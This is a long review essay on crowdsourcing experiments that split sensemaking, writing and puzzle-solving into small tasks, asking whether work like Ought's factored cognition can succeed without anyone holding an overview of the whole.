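*Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013) describes a system designed to work without anyone seeing the whole. It sorts short texts, such as travel tips, into a hierarchy of categories, using tasks that take a worker about 20 seconds.

The researchers reached the design after several failures. At first, each worker saw the growing hierarchy and tried to improve it, but once it had 50 categories it took too long to read. The researchers then asked workers which categories meant the same thing, but workers disagreed about whether "air travel" was the same as "flying" or broader. When asked for categories that would fit at least two of the eight to ten tips on the screen, workers came up with ones as general as "advice" and "good tips".

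Workers did better when they named a category for one tip at a time. A person who reads a tip about airport security can guess that other tips will cover it too. As with the article on blocked drains, the workers already had a rough idea of the whole.

In the final version, workers suggest a category for each tip, other workers vote for the best suggestions, and others judge whether each tip fits each remaining category. A program then builds the hierarchy. It deletes categories with fewer than two tips, removes one of any two categories that share more than 75% of their tips, and puts a small category under a larger one if more than 75% of its tips are also in the larger one. No worker needs to see the result. The program coordinates the work using all the judgments, but it doesn't interpret the words.

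Chilton and colleagues tested Cascade on 22 tips about editing your own writing, 67 about working on side projects after a day's work and 100 about travel. On average, 50% of Cascade's categories matched a category from at least one of four experts, compared with 55% when each expert was matched against the other three. This comparison favors Cascade, because it had one more expert to match. Cascade was also further behind on the two larger sets, with 50% against 70% and 53% against 64%. Running it on the travel set cost $224, about three times the average expert's fee.

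The researchers themselves judged that 13% to 27% of the categories had a structural error, depending on the set. For example, the program put "commitment" under "prioritizing" because most tips about one were also about the other. A person who looked at the finished hierarchy would probably have noticed the error, and Chilton and colleagues suggest adding such a check.

Paul André, Aniket Kittur and Steven Dow varied context more directly in a 2014 paper, *Crowd Synthesis*. According to Luther and colleagues, the workers in this study categorised barnstars, awards that Wikipedia editors give one another. Wang's summary for a graduate class, *Crowd synthesis*, describes an experiment with two stages. In the first, workers made the texts shorter and more focused by labelling a text alone, labelling texts with ten in view, or comparing and grouping texts. A further condition kept the raw text.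 In the second stage, workers sorted the material one after another, and each saw the categories earlier workers had made.

Labelling with ten texts in view led to the most accurate categories, at the most useful level of generality. Labelling from the raw text did almost as well except on level of generality, so seeing ten texts mainly helped workers judge how broad a category should be. Someone who sees one award can tell what it is for, but not whether the collection needs a category for "fighting vandalism" or a broader one for "maintenance". Wang is cautious about some of the results because ten seems an arbitrary number, the two professional raters disagreed with each other, and the paper discusses coarse-grained recall, one of its measures, without giving the original values.

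Showing workers the existing categories also has a drawback, which *Alloy*, by Chang, Kittur and Hahn, points out: later workers inherit the mistakes of earlier ones. The three also argue that Cascade gives workers too little context, and cite a case in which it produced both "green" and "seafoam green" as top-level categories. Their system lets workers choose what to look at. A worker starts with four random excerpts and keeps swapping them until all four seem to belong to different categories, then searches the whole collection for similar excerpts. Workers sampled about 15 excerpts on average, from collections of 75 to 160.

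On four of these collections, 84% of Alloy's categories matched those of people who had read everything, compared with 50% for a simplified version of Cascade. Alloy cost about $20 per collection and Cascade $71. Alloy also uses machine learning to do much of the grouping, so sampling alone doesn't explain its better results. Still, the workers got a useful sense of the whole collection from a fraction of it because they could decide when they had seen enough.

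### What a short overview leaves out

An overview can even be more useful than the complete material when the reader is short of time. In a second experiment, Luther and colleagues asked 115 people to plan a six-class psychology course in 20 minutes. Everyone could search the web. Some also received eight syllabuses, and others received an outline that crowd workers had made by merging those syllabuses.

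The workers had made the outlines in two ways. In a chain, each worker merged one more syllabus into the result so far, which took seven rounds. In a tournament, workers merged the syllabuses in pairs and then merged the results, which took three rounds. The researchers scored each plan against the eight topics that appeared in the most syllabuses:

| What participants received | Score |
|---|---|
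| Web search only | 0.32 |
| Web search and all eight syllabuses | 0.35 |
| Web search and a chain outline | 0.28 |
| Web search and a tournament outline | 0.41 |

Only the tournament outline made a significant difference. The outlines had some advantage on this measure because they listed topics by how many syllabuses included them. But the chain outlines were ordered the same way, and people who received one did no better than people who received nothing extra.

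The chain lost more material than the tournament. On average, 54.8% of topics survived each merge in the chain, compared with 70% in the tournament. If every topic had the average chance of surviving each merge, a topic from one of the first two syllabuses would have about a 1.5% chance of surviving all seven merges in the chain, while any topic in the tournament would have a 34% chance of surviving all three. In practice, popular topics last longer, so an outline tends to keep what many sources have in common and lose what only one mentions.

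The summaries in context trees had a similar weakness. Workers who had only the film's top summary did significantly worse than those who used the whole tree, while workers on the story could manage without the lower summaries. Verroios and Bernstein explain that the story's top summary briefly mentioned almost every important event, but the film's mentioned few particular scenes. It takes about 120 words to describe a girl caught between her scientist grandfather and her fundamentalist father, which gives a good idea of what the film is about but leaves out most of what happens.

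Even the story is easier than an unsolved case, because Figueroa explains the snow and the hot wall to her superiors in the last scene. The workers who summarised that scene only had to pass her explanation on, and workers who rated the earlier scenes could then read the original text with the solution in front of them. A detective with fifteen witness statements has no such explanation. In such a case the snow, like the rented van, would be a detail that nobody yet has a reason to keep, and "an officer put out the flames on a man's jacket" would be a good summary.

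## Who kept track of the whole in articles written by crowds?

An article on unclogging a drain has no hidden solution, so losing a detail like the snow does less damage. The article still has to cover the main methods without repetition, with each piece of advice where a reader will look for it. The Knowledge Accelerator is the strongest evidence that crowd workers can manage this without a supervisor. Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur built the system and used it to produce articles on 11 questions with Mechanical Turk workers.

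### From web pages to an article

The workers found sources, picked out useful passages, sorted them and turned them into text. Chang and colleagues, whose Alloy system did the sorting, collected passages on questions of the same kind by first asking each worker for the five web pages that best answered the question. Other workers then highlighted useful passages in the top pages. Sixteen workers produced 75 passages from seven pages for a question about a blocked bathtub drain, and 11 produced 160 passages from 20 pages for one about reducing a carbon footprint.

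At this stage a worker needs to know little besides the question, because they can tell from it that a sentence about plungers is worth keeping.

Sorting is harder, because the right group for a passage depends on what the other passages are about. Each of Alloy's first ten workers picks four contrasting passages, highlights one to three keywords in each, and marks which of the nine closest search results belong with it. A program uses their judgments to group most of the collection. For larger collections, five more workers then merge duplicate groups, such as "sunlight" and "natural lighting". Finally, another ten workers look through the groups, name them, and find a place for the leftover passages, in batches of up to 20.

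The groups give the article its structure, and workers then write and edit the text. *The Knowledge Accelerator* used a pattern called vote-then-edit, in which workers vote on existing versions of a passage and so see more than one attempt at it before they edit.

*The Knowledge Accelerator* also capped pay at $1 per task. At $10 an hour, the rate Verroios and Bernstein used for their estimates, that pays for six minutes of work. A finished article cost about $100, so no task accounted for more than about 1% of the total.

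### What readers' ratings can show

*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the system, reports that paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages. These pages, some of them written by well-known experts, included the top five Google results for each question and any source that the article cited more than three times.

The articles did not beat travel sites. Kittur attributed this to travel being a strong internet commodity, which presumably makes the competing pages very good. The question may also have been harder to divide, since choosing the *best* day trips from Barcelona means comparing all of them. But Alloy sorted the Barcelona passages almost as well as people who had read them all, so if dividing the work did cause a problem, it probably arose after the sorting.

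The comparison favours the crowd in one respect, because its article combined material from many pages, including some it competed against, and so could easily cover more methods than any one of them. This helps readers, but the advantage comes from using several sources, which a single writer could also have done. A better test of whether the article suffered from having no overseer would compare it with one written by a competent person given the same passages and the same $100.

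Readers can also judge coherence much better than correctness. They notice repetition, bad order and missing explanations, so good ratings are fair evidence that an article was coherent but weaker evidence that it was correct. One of the articles was about a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light, and a reviewer without a broken console can't tell whether the repair works. Two sections could also give incompatible advice that only someone who tried both would discover. Researchers could measure this by planting a few contradictions among the sources and counting how many reach the finished article.

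Making the articles coherent seems to have been expensive. According to Spice, Kittur thought the cost might fall substantially if the system presented its results as a list or in another simple form. If sorting cost about $20, as in Chang and colleagues' tests, finding the material and writing it up cost around $80.

### How the program compares passages

No worker reads the entire collection, but Alloy's program processes all of it. The program multiplies the number of times each keyword occurs in one passage by the number of times it occurs in another. If "plunger" occurs three times in the first and twice in the second, its value is 6. The program then learns from the workers' examples how much weight to give each keyword. The weights matter because the workers' choices vary in quality. One worker, for example, highlighted "plunger", "use" and "a".

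The result is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the two passages belong together. To compare two groups of passages, A and B, the program averages the estimates for every pair with one passage from each:

similarity of A and B = (sum of the estimates for all such pairs) ÷ (passages in A × passages in B)

Each passage starts as its own group. The program repeatedly joins the two most similar groups and stops when the highest similarity between any two groups is below 0.5.

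A collection of 100 passages contains 4,950 pairs, and the program covers them all. So Alloy solves the coverage problem that made the fifteen witness statements difficult, but only for one relation between passages, whether they are about the same topic. Suppose one passage recommends a chemical drain cleaner, and another says not to use a plunger while there are chemicals in the drain. The program may put the first under "chemicals" and the second under "plungers". Its calculation doesn't represent that the second is a warning to anyone who has followed the first.

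For a household question, grouping by topic is usually enough. Someone who wants to try a plunger can read the section on plungers and ignore the others. Because the sections depend so little on each other, the list of groups gives an author most of the overview they would need.

### Workers who see the list of groups

The second set of workers in Alloy do see something like the whole. They start by reviewing all the existing groups, which Chang and colleagues say gives every worker "the same global context". If there are too many groups for one task, workers merge them in batches until the list is short enough for one person to review. The researchers assume that the final list should be "manageable by a single person", because a longer one would be of little use.

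They also tested what happens without this stage. One version used 10 workers for the first task and 10 for the second. The other used all 20 for the first task and had the program place any leftover passages. Two graduate students had read each full collection, sorted it separately and then agreed on a standard.

The score, normalised mutual information, measures how much one sorting reveals about another:

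score = shared information ÷ average of the information in the two sortings

Suppose one person sorts four passages into two groups of two. If a second person makes the same groups, each sorting contains one bit of information, the sortings share that bit, and the score is 1. If each of the second person's groups has one passage from each of the first person's groups, knowing one sorting doesn't help to predict the other, and the score is 0.

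| Question | The two students, against each other | Ten workers on each task | Twenty workers on the first task | Program without workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclogging a bathtub drain | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.550 | 0.512 |
| Growing more tomatoes | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.467 | 0.537 |
| What a planet needs for life | 0.477 | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
| Day trips from Barcelona | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.633 | 0.704 |

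The program in the last column uses latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the patterns of words they contain. Chang and colleagues tried several settings for it and reported the best, so its scores are probably a little high.

Even so, having half of the workers use a list of the groups made a large difference. The crowd version with both tasks averages 0.660 on these four questions, almost as high as the agreement between the students. The version without the second task used the same number of people but averages 0.519, lower than the 0.555 of the program that used no workers.

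The experiment doesn't prove that the list caused the improvement. The second set of workers also judged the most awkward passages, which the program otherwise had to place alone, and their judgments might have helped without the list. Researchers could test this by giving some workers the same leftover passages but hiding most of the groups. Workers who can't see most of the groups are likely to create duplicates, though, so the list probably accounts for part of the gain.

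The students' scores also show that reading everything does not produce one correct overview. On the question about planets, two people who had read all 88 passages agreed only moderately. When two other readers sorted ten years of Wikipedia editors' discussions about hummus, they couldn't settle on a single standard and found that both of their versions were valid. An author can choose one reasonable arrangement and stick to it, but a crowd needs a way to choose, and Alloy uses a majority vote.

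The choice was quite stable. Chang and colleagues repeated the drain and tomato sortings 11 times with different workers, 440 in total. The results averaged 0.819 and 0.783 when scored against each other, higher than when scored against the students' standard. The workers may have arrived at similar arrangements because of the passages, the design of the tasks, or what most people already know about drains and tomatoes.

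To reduce the influence of ordinary knowledge, the researchers also tried 135 papers from an academic conference and used the conference's own sessions as the standard. Alloy scored 0.748, against 0.725 for the best program without workers. Its lead was larger on the six household and general questions, where it averaged 0.634 against the best such program's 0.550. The smaller lead on the papers may mean that workers contribute less when they don't know the subject. But this was only one collection, and the programs could use the full papers while workers saw only the abstracts.

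### Starting from an outline

CrowdForge, a system Kittur had helped build in 2011, used a simpler method in which one worker planned the whole article. For an article about New York City, that worker wrote an outline with headings such as "Getting there" and "Neighborhoods". Several workers then supplied one fact each for each heading, another worker turned the facts into a paragraph, and a program joined the paragraphs. An average article took 36 tasks and cost $3.26. Nobody had to read the finished article, but the worker who wrote the outline had decided what it would cover.

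CrowdForge compared crowd-written articles with articles by single authors, a comparison missing from the Knowledge Accelerator's ratings. Eight workers each wrote the whole article alone for $3.05. Fifteen raters scored each article out of 5 for its use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure and general appeal. The five crowd articles averaged 4.01 and the eight solo articles 3.75, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The Simple English Wikipedia article on the city scored 3.95.

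People who could see the whole article did slightly worse than people who couldn't. This is evidence that an article about a city doesn't need someone overseeing it throughout. But the solo articles were only about 60% as long, and $3.05 is very little for researching and writing one. The solo authors may have had an excellent overview but no reason to do more work. Ought's copies of a motivated person wouldn't have that problem, so they wouldn't get the same advantage from dividing the work.

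The outline was also a weak point. One worker wrote a bad outline, which damaged every later stage of that article. In a separate test, 20 workers each saw three existing outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and combined the best parts. Judges who compared a combined outline with an original chose the combined one 61% of the time. The overview improved when workers could compare several versions, and the outlines were short enough for one person to do this in a single task.

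Kittur later objected to starting with a structure at all. "You don't just pick an arbitrary structure and fill-in the blanks," he told Spice. An author gathers information, decides what is important or missing, and then arranges the material. The Knowledge Accelerator therefore collects passages before choosing sections. This improves on CrowdForge for people who know little about the subject, since they can't write a good outline before reading about it.

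CrowdForge's hardest test shows more clearly how an overview can come from outside the crowd. The designers wanted workers to write a newspaper article based on a paper in the journal *Science* about how social influence affects the popularity of songs in an artificial music market. Two professional journalists helped identify the usual structure of such an article, including a lead, an account of what the scientists did, and a quotation from an expert. The final workflow had 31 kinds of task, used 262 judgments from workers, and cost about $100.

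At first, workers received the whole paper and had to name the most important thing a reader should know, which was too much for one task. The designers did better when they gave workers condensed material, such as the abstract, with another paper's abstract and news lead as an example. Seven of the first ten leads then included the main point, that social influence helps to determine success. But the scientists who did the study had written the abstract, and they knew the research better than anyone, so the workers were rewriting an expert's overview for a new audience.

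None of the 16 leads or eight descriptions that experts assessed mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. One of the paper's authors said that many real reporters had missed the same point, and the journalist thought that newspaper readers and scientists care about different things. The omission is therefore poor evidence that dividing the work was to blame or that somebody needed to see more.

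### Choosing a goal for a story

In fiction, a change to one scene can require changes in several others, so writers can't work on scenes independently, as they might with sections of an article. Mechanical Novel, a 2017 system for writing short stories on Mechanical Turk, has workers alternate between reflection, when they choose a high-level goal for improving the story, and revision, when they break that goal into smaller changes and make them. In a field experiment, the system produced better stories than a workflow in which workers improved a draft one after another.

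The goal gives workers a short shared overview of the story. If they agree that a character needs a stronger motive, someone editing the third scene has a reason to make a change that also fits the fifth. But to choose a good goal, someone has to know the draft well enough to see what is wrong with it. The result is encouraging for factored cognition because it suggests that crowd workers can decide what a whole story needs, though it doesn't suggest that a story can do without anyone considering it as a whole.

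### Whether design and software count as an overview

*The Knowledge Accelerator* claims that an overview can emerge "entirely through the small contributions of individuals", while the subtitle of Carnegie Mellon's announcement is "Non-experts Produce Coherent Reports With Only Computer Seeing Big Picture". Both descriptions are defensible. No worker had to supervise the article, but a program compared all the passages and a list represented all the groups. The system therefore combines two of the four arrangements described earlier, a shared overview and a coordinator, with a program as the coordinator.

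The designers also contributed by deciding that the material should become an article divided into sections by topic, and that sorting should come before writing. Somebody also had to decide how much each worker would see. *How We Write with Crowds*, a study of crowd-writing systems, concludes that this kind of writing "requires significant system design attention", both to the workers as people and to how they deal with each other and the task. A solo writer makes many of these decisions while writing and may hardly notice them.

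A supporter of factored cognition can accept all this, because nothing about Alloy's program requires one mind that understands the collection. Ought never ruled out programs that pass information around, and workers built Alloy's list of groups themselves. People could even make the comparisons instead of the program. Parent and Eskenazi used five workers for each pair of dictionary definitions. At that rate, the 4,950 pairs in a collection of 100 passages would need 24,750 judgments, which is too many for a $20 job but feasible for fast copies of a model.

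The designers also did a different job from a supervisor's. Their overview was of a type of article rather than any particular one, so they could use one workflow for 11 different questions without needing to know how to repair a PlayStation or grow tomatoes. If a few people can design a workflow once and others can use it thousands of times, we can reasonably treat the design as part of the method. Christiano and colleagues' training scheme reuses human demonstrations in much the same way.

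This reply is convincing for tasks like those the designers had in mind, but much less so for an unfamiliar problem, because choosing to group passages by topic already takes substantial knowledge of how the parts will fit together. In the story of the burning flat, a program that grouped passages by keyword might put the snow with passages about the weather and the hot wall with passages about the fire. A designer who already knew the solution could add a task asking workers about everything the officers touched, and the crowd would then have a good chance of solving the case.

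Bosch, which supported the research, began adapting the Knowledge Accelerator to collect diagnostic and repair information about complex products. This use is harder than writing about drains because the right repair often depends on a combination of symptoms. If an engineer knows which symptoms interact, the workflow can include a step that compares them, but if nobody knows, the workers would have to work out how to divide the problem as well as do the work. Turkomatic tested more directly whether crowd workers could do this, by asking them to split up jobs themselves.

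## Were the failures due to untrained workers and poor interfaces?

Turkomatic, presented by Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann in 2012, has workers plan the job themselves. This makes it one of the few crowd systems that divide work in the same direction as Ought's tree. Unsupervised workers on Mechanical Turk had trouble with the planning, so the designers informally tried two remedies. According to 1cademy (2021), a website of student notes on research, one was to use an expert crowd from the University of California, Berkeley, and the other was to let the requester watch a Mechanical Turk crowd and step in. The jobs were writing an essay, creating a blog and answering a query in ordinary language.

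Both remedies worked. 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2021) reports that both crowds produced usable solutions, that the experts did so quickly, and that every plan a requester edited led to a correct solution.

The experts' success suggests that the original workers lacked skill, but they may also have lacked context. 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* points out that workers who plan without the requester have a limited understanding of what the requester wants. A requester who edits the plan supplies that understanding. People at Berkeley may have had a good idea of what a Berkeley researcher expects from an essay.

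Some of the unsupervised workers also knew that things had gone wrong. According to 1cademy (2021), eager workers joined plans that were already off course and tried to repair them, and several emailed the designers to suggest improvements. They understood the job well enough to criticise the plan but had no way to change it, a problem that a better interface could fix.

An essay can turn out well in many ways. A mystery has one answer, so researchers can trace where a crowd lost it.

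### Two mysteries solved and one lost by a vote

Li, Luther and North (2018), in *CrowdIA*, gave three mysteries to Mechanical Turk workers through a pipeline of five steps:

1. Workers rate the relevance of each document, and a majority vote decides which ones to keep.
2. One worker extracts the important facts as short statements, and another reviews them.
3. Workers tag each statement with any possible answer it mentions, such as a suspect, and with the type of evidence it provides. A program then collects the statements about each possible answer into a profile.
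4. Workers compare the profiles and vote for the most likely answer.
5. One worker writes up the winning profile, and another reviews the account.

The easy mystery consisted of three short documents about a trampled flowerbed. Five workers, each doing one whole step alone, correctly blamed the girl with muddy shoes. This tested whether strangers could hand work to one another, but it provides little evidence about how well they would do with small slices of a step.

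In the moderate mystery, 76 workers read nine documents about a murder based on the board game Clue, and correctly named Miss Scarlett as the murderer. The researchers had told them to tag each statement as evidence of means, motive or opportunity. These categories fitted the puzzle exactly, because all three suspects had a motive but only Miss Scarlett also had the right weapon and opportunity. The workers still had to read and judge the evidence, but the researchers had already decided how it would fit together.

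The difficult mystery came from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. It had 13 documents, and 135 workers tried to find the target of a planned bombing. The correct answer, the New York Stock Exchange, reached the final comparison but lost by one vote to North Bergen, New Jersey, where the terrorists had stored the explosives in a carpet shop. One voter chose North Bergen because of the explosives found there.

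Three other voters might easily have chosen correctly. But the voters also had an incomplete profile, because nobody in step 2 had extracted the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the Exchange.

The tags may have made this worse. Li and colleagues assumed that the target would have the most suspicious activity, and had workers tag statements with the known terrorists, weapon and time. But people planning an attack have good reason to avoid suspicious activity at the target, and there may be a lot of evidence about the place where they keep the bomb. More skilled voters would have faced the same problem.

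### The same plot with longer documents

*Dropping the Baton* used the same plot, with some names changed, to find out why the crowd had struggled. It used 15 documents, most about 400 words long, compared with at most 210 words in the original exercise. Five of the 15 were irrelevant and deliberately misleading, with similar crimes, dates and weapons. The hiring requirements were also lower. Workers needed a 90% approval rate on earlier jobs and could live anywhere, whereas CrowdIA had recruited only in the United States.

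Every worker received a short overview with the type of bomb, the date and time of the attack, and the names of the four terrorists. It did not mention that three of them used aliases.

The study tested four versions of the pipeline with 325 workers. In one version, the researchers used the exercise's answer sheet to give each step correct input, and each worker saw one item. In the other three, each step received the previous step's output, and each worker saw one item, three items or all of them, depending on the version. To make the groups of three, a program put together items that mentioned the same people, places or other details, with each item in only one group. The groups therefore covered few of the possible pairs of documents, but those pairs were more likely than average to be connected.

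None of the three crowds that relied on earlier workers' output found the Stock Exchange. The crowd with one item per worker chose a flat in Queens listed under two of the terrorists' aliases. The crowd with three items per worker chose "new york state", and the crowd whose workers each had all the items chose Springfield, Virginia.

### Where the clue disappeared

One of the terrorists, Joed Shearper, used the alias Devon Citopper. Under that name he worked for a vending-machine company and had a vendor's pass to the Stock Exchange. The pass matters a great deal to someone who knows that Citopper is Shearper.

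| | One document per worker | Three documents | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in step 1 | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Relevant documents kept, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Irrelevant documents kept, out of 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Kept the document about the Exchange | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relevant documents ignored in step 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Statements extracted in step 2 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Extracted a statement about the Exchange | No | No | No |

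Workers who saw one document at a time rejected three relevant ones, two because they lacked context and one through carelessness. The first two referred to terrorists only by aliases that a different document explained, and the document about the Exchange was probably one of them. The third mentioned a terrorist by the name in the instructions, but most of its raters still called it irrelevant.

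Seeing more documents appears to help in step 1, but the result from showing workers all 15 is very weak evidence. Two of the three workers gave meaningless explanations for all 15 documents, and as a majority they could decide every vote without reading anything. The group discarded only one document, and discarding one at random would have had a one in three chance of removing an irrelevant one.

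The result for slices of three depends on which of the paper's figures is right. If workers kept nine relevant documents and one irrelevant one, discarding five documents at random would do equally well less than 2% of the time. But according to the paper's account of step 2, workers received 12 documents, three of them irrelevant. Random discarding would match that about 24% of the time. It would match the result for workers who saw one document at a time about 29% of the time.

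The workers' written answers are better evidence that a wider view helped. In step 2, for example, a worker with three documents connected the addresses for some phone numbers with the owners' jobs, which revealed who was behind some mysterious calls. A worker with one document could not have done this. But a wider view also led workers to make false connections. One worker linked a call from the Netherlands, which did involve the terrorists, to some Dutch passports from a different crime.

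The advantage of the wider slices disappeared in step 2. Not counting the documents that workers ignored, the crowds used seven, six and five relevant documents. The crowd that had kept every relevant document used the fewest, and it extracted less than half as many statements as the crowd that saw documents one at a time.

Only four people had a chance to extract the decisive clue. Step 2 used one worker and one reviewer for each slice, so two people received the document about the Exchange in the version with slices of three, and two more received it in the version with all the documents. In the other version, the document never reached Step 2. Four people's failure to record the clue would be weak evidence of a general problem by itself, but workers in CrowdIA also missed the fact that a terrorist worked at the Exchange, even though their documents were shorter and they had been better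 screened.

Overall, workers extracted around half of the 19 statements that the researchers considered most important. *Dropping the Baton* recommends hiring more people for this step. That would be a cheap solution if each reader had an even, independent chance of noticing each statement, because three readers would together catch 7 in 8. But readers are likely to miss the same fact if they all lack the background that shows why it matters. Li and colleagues thought this had happened with the facts their workers missed, which concerned the terrorists' cover activities and weren't obvious early in an investigation.

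### Which mistakes would better workers avoid?

The researchers sorted the workers' errors into five types. The remedies in the last column are plausible ones that the study did not test.

| Type of error | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient context | Rejecting a document because it uses a terrorist's alias | A list of aliases, or the document that explains them |
| Misinterpretation | Treating "Sudan and Afghanistan", where a terrorist had trained, as a possible target | More careful readers |
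| Inattention to the facts provided | Choosing the carpet shop's basement as a target, although the explosives left it days before the attack | More careful readers, or reminders during the task |
| Misunderstanding the task | Rejecting a document about how the terrorists raised money because it didn't give the location | Clearer instructions |
| Low effort | Writing "good" as an explanation | Better pay or screening |

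Better workers or clearer instructions would probably prevent four of these five types. But counting the types doesn't measure how much damage each did. A meaningless explanation may do no harm if two other workers read the document properly, while one rejected document can make the right answer impossible to find.

Poor work also became more common as slices grew. In step 1, one of the 45 workers with a single document gave a meaningless explanation, compared with four of the 15 workers with three documents. Workers had to explain every rating, so a worker with all fifteen documents had fifteen explanations to write. Seeing more documents therefore meant much more tedious work, so it is hard to judge how much the extra context could have helped a willing worker.

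Requiring workers to write more did not solve the problem in step 2. The researchers suspected that workers were writing only the minimum number of statements, so they repeated the step with 38 new workers and required at least two. Most wrote exactly two, and the quality did not improve. The same step had worked well with easier documents of 50 to 100 words, so 400 words of a dense intelligence report may have been too much for one small task. The researchers suggested splitting the step further, for example by having some workers highlight passages before others rewrote them. That would change the interface without telling any worker more about the rest of the case.

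### How errors spread and sometimes disappeared

Cedric Whappadder owned a carpet shop, and someone was coming to collect explosives from him. A worker in step 2 wrote instead that Whappadder had announced he would pick up a carpet. The mistake ended up in the final account. When the researchers asked four more pairs of workers to write up the same profile, three of the pairs repeated it.

The researchers call this an inherited error. They use "compounding" for errors that workers add because of earlier ones, such as linking a true fact to an irrelevant one because both happened in April. Experts usually check the source before relying on someone else's analysis. Most of these workers accepted what they received, and by step 3 they had only the extracted statements, so they couldn't check the original documents.

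Other errors were corrected by chance in later steps, and the researchers call these corrections "accidental cures". Some irrelevant statements dropped out in step 3 because workers could not connect them to the bomb, the date or the four names. In step 4, workers realised that "carpet" was a code word for explosives and guessed that the target was near the shop. Nobody had asked the workers to correct earlier work, but they did so because they were comparing the evidence with the known facts.

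These fixes worked much better on false information than on missing information. Workers can reject a silly statement because they can see it, but no profile of the Exchange reached step 4, so workers there could at best infer the general area. Li and colleagues saw the same difference in the earlier study, where the crowd recovered from keeping an irrelevant document but not from failing to extract important facts.

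It therefore seems sensible to keep doubtful material in the early steps and let later workers remove it, but those workers then have to read all of it. The version with all fifteen documents kept nearly everything, and the workers in step 2 then ignored half the relevant documents.

Workers could also reason quite well from bad material. One worker who chose Springfield explained that two other places had no direct connection to the terrorists and a third seemed to be somebody's home. This is a fair process of elimination. The researchers thought it more logical than choosing the flat in Queens, even though Springfield is much farther from the Exchange. None of the workers who compared three or more profiles gave a meaningless explanation.

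The version with correct input seems to support the view that the separate steps were at fault. Its final account contained all six key facts, while the other three versions' accounts contained one, none and one. *Dropping the Baton* concludes that a chain of steps can work if each step improves.

However, the researchers prepared this input using the answer sheet. They knew which 19 statements to include and marked those that became evidence only in combination with others. The workers who wrote the successful account started from a complete profile of the right target. They showed that strangers can turn a good profile into a good explanation, but someone who knew the solution had already made the difficult connections.

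### No way back to the documents

Li and colleagues also ran a small preliminary study in which each participant did all five steps. Everyone given the difficult mystery went back to revise earlier steps after finishing, and most added documents and statements. Even with all the material available, they didn't know what was important on a first reading.

By the time workers in step 4 had a theory about the plot, other people had already chosen the documents and extracted the facts, and the pipeline had no way to reopen those decisions. This problem comes from the order of the work, so it could affect excellent workers as well as poor ones.

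CrowdIA's designers planned a second, top-down pass but left testing it for future work. A reviewer, perhaps an expert, would describe where the problem was, what was wrong and how to fix it. Workers would then receive this feedback with the relevant part of the original material. An expert reviewer would be a coordinator, but the designers thought that crowds might also be able to do the reviewing.

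The experiments also lack the most useful comparison, one capable person with all fifteen documents and plenty of time. The version with all the documents doesn't provide this comparison, because different people did each step and none of them worked on the whole case. According to *Dropping the Baton*, earlier work indicated that the mystery was hard even for one committed analyst. If most analysts would also miss the Exchange, we can learn little about dividing the work from the crowd's failure. The study also tried only one mystery and ran each version's first four steps essentially once, so small differences between the versions could easily be due to chance.

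### Programmers with ten minutes each

The workers in Ought's relay experiment were more skilled. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes to add to shared notes and a shared program before a new programmer took over.

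The players started 40 problems and solved four of them in 48 hours of work, an average of 72 minutes per problem and 12 hours per solution. The organisers thought one of these players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, so a similar amount of solo work would probably have produced many more solutions. But they didn't test solo players under the same conditions. The effort was also uneven, and 15 of the problems had chains of five players or fewer. Practice might have helped too, since most players took part in only a few problems.

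Unlike the workers on the bomb plot, every player could see the entire problem and all the previous work, but players struggled to read it in time. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried.

The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. On one problem about prime numbers, earlier players had worked out that they needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This is how factored cognition is supposed to work, and it depended on an earlier player understanding the problem well enough to describe a useful piece of it.

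Some groups found better ways to hand off work as they went. They used brackets and crossed-out text to mark what later players should read or ignore, and some players spent their turns tidying the notes and listing what to do next. So the failure was probably due in part to a format that left players to organise the work themselves.

Bugs were harder to hand over. The longest chain, with 41 players, lasted nearly seven hours and made substantial progress, but one incorrect line of code remained at the end and probably prevented them from solving the problem. The line set the wrong starting value for a number's first digit, and finding the error required understanding both what the program should do and how it tried to do it. The players could all program, but that was not enough because each of them had to start reading the code again.

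That doesn't mean one person had to understand everything. One player could have spent ten minutes solving a much smaller version of the puzzle by hand, and the next could have checked the program against that answer. Another could have tested each part of the program separately. These are good small tasks, but somebody has to decide to create them when the group has no answer yet and the code looks nearly finished.

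The organiser later drew few conclusions from the experiment, because the groups' difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. That caution is fair for the overall success rate, but the bug is more informative. It shows how a group can have enough skill and all the necessary information and still fail because no one has enough time to put it together. Ought's next experiments, in 2019, used software called Mosaic, in which people worked on separate subquestions and saw only their own part of the tree.

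### Experts who could not change the plan

Professional freelancers did better than Mechanical Turk workers on complicated projects, but fixed plans limited them too. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, linked paid experts through a sequence of separate tasks and hand-offs that software could manage. According to slides by Bernstein (2017), one of the designers, such teams could improve an interface or make a quick prototype, but not design a product or engineer a complete piece of software. He and his colleagues couldn't find a process structured enough for computers to help "without over-constraining it".

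Better workers might not be enough, because workflows also held back people who knew how to do their jobs. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues that workflows constrain complex work. Workers sometimes found a better option but could not adopt it because the workflow had fixed the next steps, according to 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021). The workflow also encouraged them to think about their own step rather than the finished product. Teams organised around roles could talk and change course together.

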